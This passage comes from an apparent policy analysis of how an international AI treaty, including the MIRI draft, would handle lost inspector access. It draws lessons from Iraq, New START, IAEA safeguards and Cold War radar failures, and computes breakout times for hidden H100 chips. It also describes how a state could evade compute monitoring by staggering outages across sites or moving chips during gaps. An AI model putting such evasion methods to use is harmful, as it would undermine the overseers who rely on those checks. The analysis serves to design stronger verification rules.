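This account relies heavily on interviews with officials of a defeated government. The investigators found no written plan for reviving the weapons, only an understanding among Saddam's lieutenants, drawn from long association with him and his infrequent remarks. The account still fits Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because in it Iraq was hiding weakness, as Britain did in the 1930s. If it carries over to AI, a government with fewer working chips than its rivals believe would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

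Spies may not be able to make up for lost inspectors. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether Iraq had the weapons. A foreign agency that recruited one of them could have heard a sincere report of weapons that did not exist. It might have counted this as independent confirmation of what the obstruction suggested, although both resulted from Saddam's ambiguity.

Defenders of the invasion could still say the suspicion about Saddam's intentions was correct. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, quotes the Survey Group's finding that he wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild. According to the Arms Control Association, President Bush argued after the Survey Group's report came out that Saddam had kept "the intent to produce weapons of mass destruction". But a state that wants to cheat one day is not yet breaking out,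 and responses designed for a breakout are far too severe for it.

### New START, 2022 to 2026

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The two also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other whenever treaty items moved or changed status. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in a law journal.

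Access was first lost in March 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic, not because of cheating. The United States ended its part in the pause in June 2022, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia argued that inspections would be one-sided because closed airspace and visa difficulties kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling, and that the treaty's exemption covered problems at particular sites, but Russia had not named any.

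In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Neither condition had much to do with how the inspections worked. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February but promised to respect the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches.

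The United States responded by withholding much the same things. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it withheld its half-yearly data on 30 March. From 1 June it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and stopped sharing telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. It called these steps lawful, proportionate and reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. The United States still kept to the treaty's limits and published its own totals (1,419 deployed warheads as of March 2023). Both countries also continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which helps prevent a launch from being mistaken for an attack.

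American officials found Russia in violation of its duty to allow inspections, but they never treated the suspension as proof that it was exceeding the limits. They assessed its warheads separately in yearly reports to Congress. The January 2023 report judged that Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier that year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A year later the State Department judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit in 2023, as the Arms Control Association reported. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but said it might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for parts of the year.

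This looks like the slow loss of confidence that the Department had predicted. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes the Department's warning that confidence in Russia's adherence "will diminish over time" without verification. But the Department had already allowed for a small excess in 2022, so that doubt is older than the suspension. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. That small margin explains much of the doubt, because even an excellent estimate from a distance could not establish that Russia was under the limit on a given day.

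The effect of losing inspections also depends on what the treaty limits. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, thinks that satellites and similar means are probably enough to monitor the limits of 700 and 800, because missiles, submarines and bombers are large. But warheads are out of sight on top of the missiles. Under the treaty, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and inspectors then picked one missile and counted. At a hypothetical base where four of forty missiles each carried one more warhead than declared, a single random pick would find a violation 10% of the time. Ten such inspections in a year, the most the treaty allowed, would find at least one about 65% of the time. After the suspension, there were no inspections and no declarations to check.

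The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to those on submarines. The United States judged, based on satellites and other national technical means, that nothing on this scale had happened during the gap. The details of that evidence are classified, so outsiders have to take the finding partly on trust. But the US government had also accused Russia of violating the treaty in other ways and had no obvious wish to excuse it.

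On the evidence so far, Russia was using access as leverage in the dispute over Ukraine. American countermeasures did not restore access. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limits but declined to discuss American doubts about whether it was doing so.

The suspension later became an argument against the treaty itself. House Republicans Mast and Self cited it in a January 2026 letter and wrote that New START no longer advanced meaningful arms control with Russia (Mast and Self 2026). The Kremlin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the outcome by pointing out that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, RFE/RL's Russian service reported.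 Later that month an American official said there was not even an informal agreement to keep to the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

It may now be harder to find out what Russia does next. The Senate had required the executive branch to report every year on compliance and to notify senators of any sign that Russia planned to break out. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* notes that these duties ended with the treaty.

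### The three cases compared

| Case | Signal | What others concluded | What proved true | Time to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Cut seals, covered cameras and expelled inspectors, December 2002 | It would make plutonium for bombs within months | It did, and tested a device in October 2006 | About a year to see the empty pond; almost four years to the test |
| Iraq | Obstruction until 1998; no inspectors from December 1998 to November 2002 | It had hidden weapons and active programmes | No stockpiles, though Saddam hoped to rebuild later | Almost six years from the inspectors' departure, and an invasion |
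| New START | Refused inspections from August 2022; stopped data in February 2023 | Russia had broken its access duties; the warhead limit was uncertain | No large excess up to the end of 2024, perhaps a small one | Large excess judged year by year; small excess still unresolved |

The last column may be optimistic as a guide to AI. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's test, and the Survey Group could search Iraq because an army had occupied the country. A forbidden training run produces no explosion, and its result is a file that fits on a few disks. Other governments might learn of the run only when the state used the model or someone inside talked, and the run could have finished within two weeks of the monitors losing access.

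The table cannot be used to estimate the rates that Bayes' rule needs. Two of the three losses of access came from states that were not breaking out, as far as anyone has shown, but this does not imply a false-alarm rate of two in three, because the cases were not chosen at random. They are well documented because each became a crisis or ended a treaty, and quarrels over access that ended quietly left much less of a record. The table also includes no accidents of war, such as the failure of data links at nuclear plants in Ukraine, and no cases in which bombing halted ongoing inspections, as in Iran since June 2025.

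A proper count would also need the months when access continued, including those when the state was cheating. Iraq had such months too in the 1980s, when it worked on a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and it never had to turn them away.

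## Deciding what counts as a loss and how long it may last

Resolution 1441 left open what would follow if Iraq obstructed the inspectors again, and governments were still arguing about that when the invasion began. The drafters of an AI agreement could settle it in advance by deciding what a loss of access proves and how long one may last before the other parties act. They would also have to define a loss precisely, because vague definitions have caused trouble in past treaties.

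### Who has to prove what

The simplest rule treats any loss of access as a violation, of the procedural kind that Baker and colleagues describe. The other parties then have to prove only that their access ended, which a log file or a locked gate will usually show. This rule suits the expulsion of inspectors but not an accidentally cut cable. If an accident can put a country in breach of a treaty, the parties will want the penalty to be mild, and a state planning a breakout would gladly accept a mild penalty.

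Drafters could instead write a rebuttable presumption. Once the other parties have shown that access ended, they may treat the state as in breach until it shows otherwise. The burden falls on the state because it has the logs, the staff and the building, while its partners know only that they lost access. But a state with nothing left to hide may be unable to prove it, as Iraq found. The proof may also reveal too much, for example if the chips were used for secret military work during the gap.

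Under the most cautious rule, a loss of access only opens an enquiry. The state where access was lost has to answer questions and perhaps admit a visitor, but its accusers still have to prove that it did something forbidden. Governments would probably sign this rule most readily, and it would lead to the fewest false accusations. But it gives a cheating state as much time as the enquiry takes, and the accusers must prove something they could have seen only with the access they have lost.

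International fact-finding usually relies on the balance of probabilities, meaning a claim must be more likely true than not (Carlson, 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). By that standard, a loss of access alone seldom proves a breakout. In the earlier invented examples, the chance of a breakout was about 50% when access was cut in peacetime, right at the threshold, and about 4% when it was cut in wartime.

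A presumption can still be fair, because it also takes account of how the state responds afterwards. Suppose that a compliant state clears itself after 90% of losses, by showing its logs or admitting an inspector, and that a cheat does so after only 10%. A cheat is then nine times as likely as a compliant state to fail to clear itself, so a failure raises the chance of a breakout from 50% to 90%. If fighting keeps inspectors away, so that even a compliant state can clear itself only half the time, a cheat is less than twice as likely to fail, and a failure raises the chance of a breakout only from 4% to 7%. The same presumption would therefore be right 90% of the time in peacetime but only 7% of the time in that war.

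### The nuclear model

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept similar inspection agreements with the IAEA. The agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Its paragraphs 18 and 19 cover cases where inspectors cannot get the assurance they need.

Paragraph 18 lets the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, call on a state to take an action without delay if the Board decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for verification. The Board can do this even if the state has begun a formal dispute. It applied those words to Iran in November 2022 (IAEA, 2023).

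Paragraph 19 applies when the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board may then report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly without proof of diversion. But it must first consider how much assurance the existing checks provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. The IAEA has explained that the paragraph also covers cases in which "technical or other circumstances" kept it from verifying. A state can therefore be reported to the Security Council even if no one has shown that the failure was its fault.

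Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, uses the negotiating record to explain this wording. The negotiators doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion, since inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb. But states also wanted protection against reports over trivial matters, which is one reason the Board has to hear them out. Carlson adds that the Board can't conclude there was diversion simply because it doesn't know what the material was for.

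Carlson treats a state's refusal to cooperate differently. He considers it a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose, and the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether the state diverted anything. If a state has undeclared material or activities, he thinks the agency should start from the possibility that the omission was part of a plan to divert, and the state has to satisfy it otherwise. States can succeed in doing so. The Board considered undeclared activities in South Korea in 2004 and in Egypt from 2005 to 2008 very serious, but it did not find non-compliance. Carlson blames poor training and weak national regulators in both countries. He says inspectors settle minor discrepancies by asking questions.

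The template also guards against stalling. If a state objects to an inspector, the agency has to propose someone else. But if repeated objections would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board. A state can take most disputes to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19. An AI agreement would need the same exclusion, because each side in an arbitration gets 30 days to name its arbitrator, which is longer than some forbidden training runs would take.

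Paragraph 76(d) covers genuine emergencies. If a major safety problem closes a site, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for the inspectors to do their work. According to Carlson, nobody had invoked the paragraph by June 2022. He treats a loss of access as a refusal when there is no good-faith effort to find an alternative. That test would work well for AI agreements, because it is usually clear within hours whether a government has offered a substitute for a failed link, while finding out why the link failed may take weeks.

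The nuclear model's weakness is that it is slow. "Every reasonable opportunity" has no set length, and after North Korea ordered the inspectors out, the Board took 47 days to report the case. Carlson is also surprised that, after findings against six states, the agency's members still have no accepted definition of diversion or non-compliance. Vague terms let the Board adapt to complicated cases, but they also let an accused government argue over what the terms mean, and a week of argument could be enough time for an AI breakout.

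### Bans on concealment

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, like some other Cold War treaties, protected monitoring from outside. Each side would use its own national technical means, such as satellites, and would not interfere with the other's. Scher and colleagues borrowed this wording for Article X of their draft agreement, along with a ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Under these clauses, a state that blinds another's satellite is in breach even if it had nothing to hide on the ground.

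Under SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, the two sides disagreed about whether encryption impeded verification. Each side monitored the telemetry from the other's missile tests, and the treaty allowed encryption of these signals except where it impeded verification. The Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from its new missiles. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that this broke a Soviet commitment, which was only political because the United States had never ratified the treaty. The Soviet government denied that the encrypted signals mattered for verification and asked which ones the Americans needed. The United States would not answer because that would have revealed what it could intercept, so it had to prove that the encryption impeded verification without showing its evidence.

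START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, avoided the question by banning nearly all encryption of test telemetry and requiring each side to hand over its recordings. Scher and colleagues note that the parties also had to supply playback equipment and the information needed to interpret the data. An accuser now had to show only that a signal was encrypted or a tape was missing.

Paragraph 19 also depends on whether somebody can verify, but under it the agency runs the checks itself and can show its own records to the Board. A rival that relies on intercepted signals often can't show its records. An AI agreement would probably depend on both kinds of monitoring, as the draft does by having the United States and China run independent verification efforts. The inspectorate could then have the power to find that it is unable to verify, while the rules on outside monitoring would list forbidden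 acts. The list would have to be specific, because data centres encrypt their traffic for ordinary security and nobody could treat all encryption as concealment.

### What the MIRI draft would do

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not define a loss of access, but several of its articles would apply if access were lost. Article VII requires continuous checks on how declared chips are used. If the agreement's technical body judges that current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the chips must be powered off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of the draft simplifies this to a rule that a facility must shut down if nobody can verify its chips.

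This demand isn't an accusation, so it needs no proof of cheating. Satellites can also help to check compliance, because they can help to show whether a hall is drawing power, though not what its chips are computing. A compliant state could meet the demand in wartime, when it might have no other way to clear itself, but it might not want to if its army depended on those chips.

Article VII has gaps as a rule for sudden losses. It gives no deadline for switching off. The phrase "current verification methods" seems meant for cases where the technology is immature, so a host could claim that its methods are sound and that a fault has interrupted them. The United States and China, as members of the Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block an order to switch off its own data centres. The rule would also encourage sabotage, since cutting the monitoring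 cable could force a rival's data centre to close.

Article IV more simply requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP. A government that expels the inspectors therefore loses permission for new runs of that size, without anyone having to judge its motives.

For suspicions, the draft has the timetable described earlier, with an acknowledgement within 36 hours, a clarification within five days, and access within 24 hours of the Council calling a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this because digital technology develops quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. The timetable amounts to the enquiry rule. A state that misses a deadline has broken a promise, but the draft attaches no presumption to the delay.

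Another published version of the inspection article, also called *Article X*, requires a majority of the Executive Council where the main draft requires consensus. With only two members, a majority means both, so the change would matter only on a larger council. Both versions also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but neither version has a remedy like the IAEA's for a state that keeps objecting to proposed inspectors.

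The draft's "credible evidence" test for force is hard to apply to an expulsion. Expelling inspectors from a declared data centre breaches Article VII, which the test covers. But the evidence must also point to the aim of developing superintelligence, and Article II presumes that aim only for unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits in Article IV. Someone must therefore first show that a forbidden run took place, which is hard without access. The draft does not say whether a refusal of access can substitute for that proof, so two governments could read the same text and disagree about whether an expulsion permits an air strike.

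Article XV requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing state must cooperate with inspectors and either give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A state that expelled inspectors on the day it gave notice would still be in breach. The article does not cover what North Korea did in 2003, when it counted notice it had given and suspended a decade earlier towards the required period. Adding that suspended notice lapses would close this gap.

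Other drafts leave more of this undefined. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also starts with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware, test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run, and set up a hotline between leaders. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith a later protocol for outside investigators. The articles on monitoring, emergencies and disputes have no rule for a state that stops reporting. A government that stopped would face consultations, and perhaps a report to the Security Council if others suspected it of building a dangerous system. This gap is understandable because the treaty does not yet grant any access that could be lost.

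### Setting the clock

The IAEA's timeliness goals limit how long a diversion of nuclear material should go undetected. The limit depends on the type of material and how long the IAEA estimates a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. It is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been through a reactor. It is three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, because the state would have to extract them first, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium, which would need more enrichment.

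Inspectors can meet the agency's detection goals and still find a diversion too late. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal might discover the diversion after the parts were finished. The agency accepts this partly because inspections are also meant to deter, and a state that expects to be caught within a month may not try.

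For AI, what sets the clock is the number of chips out of sight. An Nvidia H100, the chip that the MIRI draft uses as its yardstick, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but training runs rarely keep chips working at that rate. Assume that they achieve 40% of it. The earlier formula for breakout time then gives:

| H100 chips out of sight | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ban) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | FLOP possible in five days |
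|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 1.7 × 10²³ |

The first section's figure of twelve days for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips assumed that each chip sustained the full 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 can do this if the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles its speed. Scher and colleagues assume such arithmetic and 50% utilization, which would divide every time in the table by 2.5.

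The draft's timetable is too slow to enforce its own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at large sites. A state with 100,000 chips would pass the limit before it had to acknowledge the complaint, and could reach 17 times the limit by the end of the fifth day. A state with 10,000 chips would pass it on the third day. If the Council called an inspection at the end of the fifth day and the host used its full 24 hours, six days would have passed. The timetable would work much better with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because 100,000 chips could do only about a fifth of that in six days.

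The five days should not be the only safeguard, because the draft also requires continuous checks at declared sites. But if those checks fail, the other parties can rely only on the deadlines for questions and visits, which need to be shorter for large sites. A rule could set the permitted gap as a share of the time a site would need to complete a forbidden run. If the parties tolerate one-tenth, 10,000 chips could go unmonitored for about seven hours under the draft's limit, or for 29 days under a limit of 10²⁶. For 100,000 chips, the figures are 42 minutes and about three days. Nobody can send an inspector within 42 minutes, so a site of that size would need resident inspectors, several independent links, or chips that stop by themselves.

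The length of a loss should be counted from the last successful check. If inspectors visit a site of 10,000 chips every week and one week find the gate locked, the chips may already have done 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP since the last visit. Counting from the day they found it locked would leave out that week. The same applies to declarations, because the MIRI draft lets states update their chip registers as rarely as every 90 days. When an update is missed, an undeclared change may already be three months old.

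Verifiers also have to add up gaps across time and across sites. A state could let ten sites of 10,000 chips go dark for six hours each on the same night, staying within the permitted seven hours at every site but gaining enough computing time for nearly nine-tenths of the forbidden run. Whether the sites could work on a single model depends on how well developers can train across scattered sites, which Harack and colleagues expect to become easy. A single site that fails for six hours every few days poses a similar problem, since a developer can save a half-trained model and resume training during the next gap.

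A FLOP count misses the other use of a gap described earlier, which is to move chips out. Two thousand H100s fill about 250 servers, which would fit in a few lorries. At a hidden site they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP every two weeks, long after monitoring resumed at the original building. So outages of gate cameras need a limit of hours, even where the computing done in the gap would be harmless. After a longer gap, inspectors should check serial numbers as well as count chips. Under a useful rule in the MIRI draft, broken or surplus chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, so a state can't explain missing chips by claiming to have scrapped them.

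### Passing the limit and having a dangerous system

A state that trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the draft's rule, but the model may not be dangerous. MIRI's summary cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, many with public weights. A government that used a seven-hour gap to reach 10²⁴ would probably have a model less capable than some that anyone could download. The government would also need good data and working code, and the run could fail.

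Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. They write that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a level at which they expect models to be safe with current algorithms. That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce the capability that takes 10²⁶ today, and 100,000 chips would do in seven hours what now takes them 29 days. The draft would slow this trend by restricting research, but it could not stop unreported work.

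The state might also start from a model it already has. The draft therefore bans further training of older models with more than 10²³ FLOP, an amount 100,000 chips could reach in 42 minutes. The danger depends mainly on how capable the older model was, and a FLOP count is a poor measure of that.

These points favor setting two deadlines after access is lost. The first, after minutes or hours, is when the inspectorate can no longer vouch that a state has kept to the limit. Passing it should lead to a demand that the state restore access or switch off the chips. The second is when the state could plausibly have trained a model more capable than any existing system. That would take far more FLOP and perhaps weeks, and setting this deadline requires an estimate from people who know what the best current models required. An agreement that treated passing the first deadline as a breakout would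 risk a confrontation over a model no better than one already in public use.

### A model clause

Somebody has to declare that access has been lost. A rival state would do so quickly, but others could easily doubt its claim. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 past agreements. Permanent treaty bodies and other institutions ran only 21% of the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. The sample is small, but it suggests that states have often preferred an institution for hostile checks. An inspectorate can also use its own records to start the time limit, without the consent of the state it is inspecting.

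The clause below treats deliberate acts as violations and unexplained losses as grounds for presuming a violation. A loss shorter than the permitted gap leads only to questions. The one-tenth share and the 90-day period are illustrative. Negotiators would have to set them together with the FLOP limit, because a strict limit offers little protection if the permitted gap is long.

1. Access to a site is lost when the inspectorate cannot complete a check that this agreement allows there, whatever the cause. The loss dates from the last completed check.
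2. The host must report a loss within one hour of learning of it and give the cause if known. The inspectorate may question the host about any loss.
3. The host must restore access, admit inspectors or verifiably switch off the chips before the unmonitored chips could have done one-tenth of the smallest forbidden training run. Losses at all of the host's sites within any 90 days count together.
4. If the host does none of these in time, the other parties may presume that it has used the chips for forbidden training. The host may rebut this by accounting for the chips and their work during the loss.
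5. Expelling inspectors, refusing a visit or disabling a monitoring device violates this agreement, whatever the chips were doing. If danger prevents a visit, the host must offer another means of checking.
6. The head of the inspectorate declares when a loss begins and ends. No party may veto a declaration about its own sites.
7. A presumption under paragraph 4 does not by itself justify the use of force.
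8. Notice of withdrawal leaves these duties in place for 12 months, and a notice that a party suspends has no further effect.

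## Telling a deliberate cut from a breakdown

Under the model clause, the clock runs whatever caused the loss of access. But the cause affects what the other parties should believe, and they usually have to work it out from a distance because only the host can see the equipment. American officers watching for Soviet missiles had only minutes to do this on two occasions in the 1960s, while inspectors in Vienna had weeks in 2022, when the war in Ukraine cut off data from nuclear plants.

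### Dead lines in Omaha, 1961

In 1961 radar stations at Thule, Greenland, and Clear, Alaska, scanned the Arctic for Soviet missiles. They sent their data to NORAD, the air defence headquarters at Colorado Springs, which passed it to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, near Omaha, Nebraska.

Late that autumn, at about five in the morning, lights on a board in SAC's underground headquarters indicated that something had gone wrong with the radars. The officers on duty knew that an enemy would logically destroy the radars first. They tried to check with Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. Fryklund (1962), who told the story in *4-Minute Nightmare* in the Washington Star the following spring, wrote that neither an attack nor a breakdown seemed likely, since intelligence agencies had seen no Soviet preparations and duplicate circuits were supposed to make a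 simultaneous failure impossible. Missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, ordered all the alert bombers, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to the runways without waiting for an explanation. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, and SAC learned that nobody had attacked the radars.

*20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* dates the alert to 24 November. Its author, Phillips, was a doctor who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he relied mainly on the political scientist Scott Sagan. He writes that all the lines between the two headquarters ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC then radioed a B-52 bomber on patrol near Thule, and its crew contacted the radar stations and reported that no attack had taken place. Phillips gets some details wrong, such as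 counting three radar stations when the third, in England, opened only in 1963. But Fryklund also reported that the backup lines met at one point, though the Pentagon would not tell him the exact cause of the failure.

SAC's officers had some reason to trust the lines. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study of the warning radars, describes two separate routes from each station. One route from Thule followed an undersea cable to Newfoundland and then ran overland through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other used radio relays through Baffin Island and Labrador. The routes stayed apart for thousands of miles, but all of them ended at Colorado Springs, and Omaha's copy of the data depended on the link from there.

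A shared point of failure can make it much more likely that two lines go down together. Suppose, for illustration, that each line is down for one hour in a thousand. If they fail independently, both are down together for one hour in a million, or about one hour every 114 years. If both pass through a relay station that is down for one hour in ten thousand, they are down together for about one hour every fourteen months. An officer who wrongly believes the lines are independent will think an accidental loss of both about a hundred times less likely than it is. One motor had caused both the dead radar display and the dead telephones, which had looked like two pieces of evidence for an attack.

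### A solar storm, 1967

By 1967 the third radar station was working, and on 23 May all three seemed to be jammed. The United States regarded jamming these radars as an act of war. Commanders put additional bombers on a "ready to launch" footing, according to CU Boulder's *1967 solar storm nearly took U.S. to brink of war*, which summarises a study by the space physicist Delores Knipp and colleagues.

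A small Air Force unit at NORAD forecast solar activity. When the command post asked whether the sun was doing anything unusual, the forecaster on duty, Arnold Snyder, answered that "half the sun has blown away". Observatories in New Mexico and Colorado had seen a large flare, and one in Massachusetts had measured record levels of radio waves from the sun. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), by Knipp and colleagues, puts the affected frequencies at 0.01 to 9 gigahertz. The warning radars worked at a little over 0.4 gigahertz, which is within that range.

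The forecasters could also test their explanation. If the sun was causing the interference, the three affected radars had to be on the daylit side of the Earth, and the interference should fade as the solar emissions did. Both predictions were correct. A Soviet jammer would have had no reason to follow either pattern.

National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* reported that an officer on duty at SAC remembered, almost fifty years later, settling the question in about ten minutes. How close the bombers came to taking off is also uncertain. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that no detailed accounts exist for each base, though some crews apparently got as far as the runway. Knipp and her colleagues believe the forecasters' information reached commanders in time to stop a launch, an inference from the timing and participants' memories.

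The Air Force was able to rule out jamming because it had started monitoring the sun years earlier. The observatories did not depend on the radars, so the radar fault could not distort the evidence used to explain it.

### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia, 2022

The IAEA monitors Ukraine's nuclear sites partly from its headquarters in Vienna, using cameras, seals and radiation monitors that send data over local phone and internet networks. The data show whether anyone has moved nuclear material. Russian forces occupied the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February 2022 and the much larger Zaporizhzhia plant on 4 March. Within days the agency had stopped receiving data from both. Ukrinform's *IAEA loses control over systems that monitor nuclear material* reported that the cause was not immediately clear. The equipment was supposed to store data on site, but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi,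 said it was uncertain how much it could hold or whether it still worked.

The IAEA stopped receiving data from Chornobyl on 27 February, according to its April report, but its *Update 80* (2022) dates the loss to the Russians' arrival on the 24th. Russian troops left on 31 March. Inspectors verified the nuclear material at the site on 26 and 27 April, which restored continuity of knowledge after about two months. Technicians also installed a satellite link so that the data no longer depended on local networks. Transmission was fully restored in May, according to the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022). In June data from two of the site's facilities stopped again, and the agency suspected a fault in its own equipment.

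The agency could not repair the connection at Zaporizhzhia in this way because it could not get there until September. It received no data from the plant from 30 May to 12 June and again from 25 June to 1 July. Both times it worked with the plant's Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, to restore the connection remotely. Energoatom's *Connection between Zaporizhzhya NPP and IAEA is reestablished* (2022) dates the first repair to 10 June, two days before the agency's date, and reports that the plant's servers had kept all the data and sent them once the link was back. The IAEA's *Update 84* (2022) confirms that the agency recovered the data from the first outage. After the second, Energoatom's *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2022) reported that the company had restored the link although Ukrainian mobile networks in the town were still down.

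The IAEA's September report (2022) attributed the wartime interruptions at both sites to local phone and internet providers. Energoatom said the Russian occupiers had cut off the Ukrainian mobile operators in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant, including Vodafone, which carried the agency's data. Energoatom was a party to the conflict and had an obvious interest in blaming the Russians, but the two accounts are compatible. If both are right, the occupiers cut the link on purpose, though not necessarily because of the cameras, and the state that had promised the data did not cut it.

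Despite the missing data, the agency said in April and again in September that it had found no indication of a proliferation concern. It had other evidence. Ukraine had filed special reports on 25 February and 4 March saying that it had lost control of the material at the two sites, and it kept reporting transfers of material at Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's three other working plants continued to send data. Inspectors visited those plants, analysts studied satellite images, and the agency described the operators as highly responsive when equipment needed fixing. A government hiding a diversion of nuclear material would have had little reason to be so helpful.

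The agency also had time to wait, because its goal is to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months and the Chornobyl gap lasted about two. By contrast, if a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips had been out of contact for the thirteen days of the first Zaporizhzhia outage, it could have done about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the MIRI draft's limit.

Finding no indication of diversion is weaker than verifying that there was none. At Zaporizhzhia, two refuelled reactors were left open so that inspectors could check the annual inventory, and by mid-July both checks were overdue. Inspectors also could not check the seals on the spent-fuel casks remotely. They checked the inventory and the seals when they arrived in September, and the agency said it would take the delay into account in its yearly conclusions about Ukraine.

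Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022) reported that Ukraine had itself rejected Grossi's earlier requests to visit Zaporizhzhia, saying that a trip would be possible only once it controlled the plant again. So for part of June the agency had no data link to the plant and had been refused a visit. That combination would look alarming in peacetime, but here the occupation explained both.

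### Silent stations in Russia, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed several specialists from the state nuclear company and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Two days later, stations at Dubna and Kirov that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data to Vienna. They belong to the worldwide network meant to detect violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. Two more Russian stations, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, thousands of kilometres to the east, stopped sending data on 13 August.

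Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the organisation that runs the monitoring network, said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Dubna and Kirov were working again by 20 August and began sending the missing data. If the operators' explanation is right, several stations had ordinary faults in the same week, as remote equipment sometimes does, and attracted attention only because of the explosion.

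Russia may have cut the data to hide what had exploded. Radioactive particles can reveal the kind of reactor or fuel involved, and American officials later said that the accident happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the type of station, since a network fault would be unlikely to affect air samplers in particular. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, also said that sending the data was voluntary, whereas a government dealing with a technical fault would more likely have mentioned the fault.

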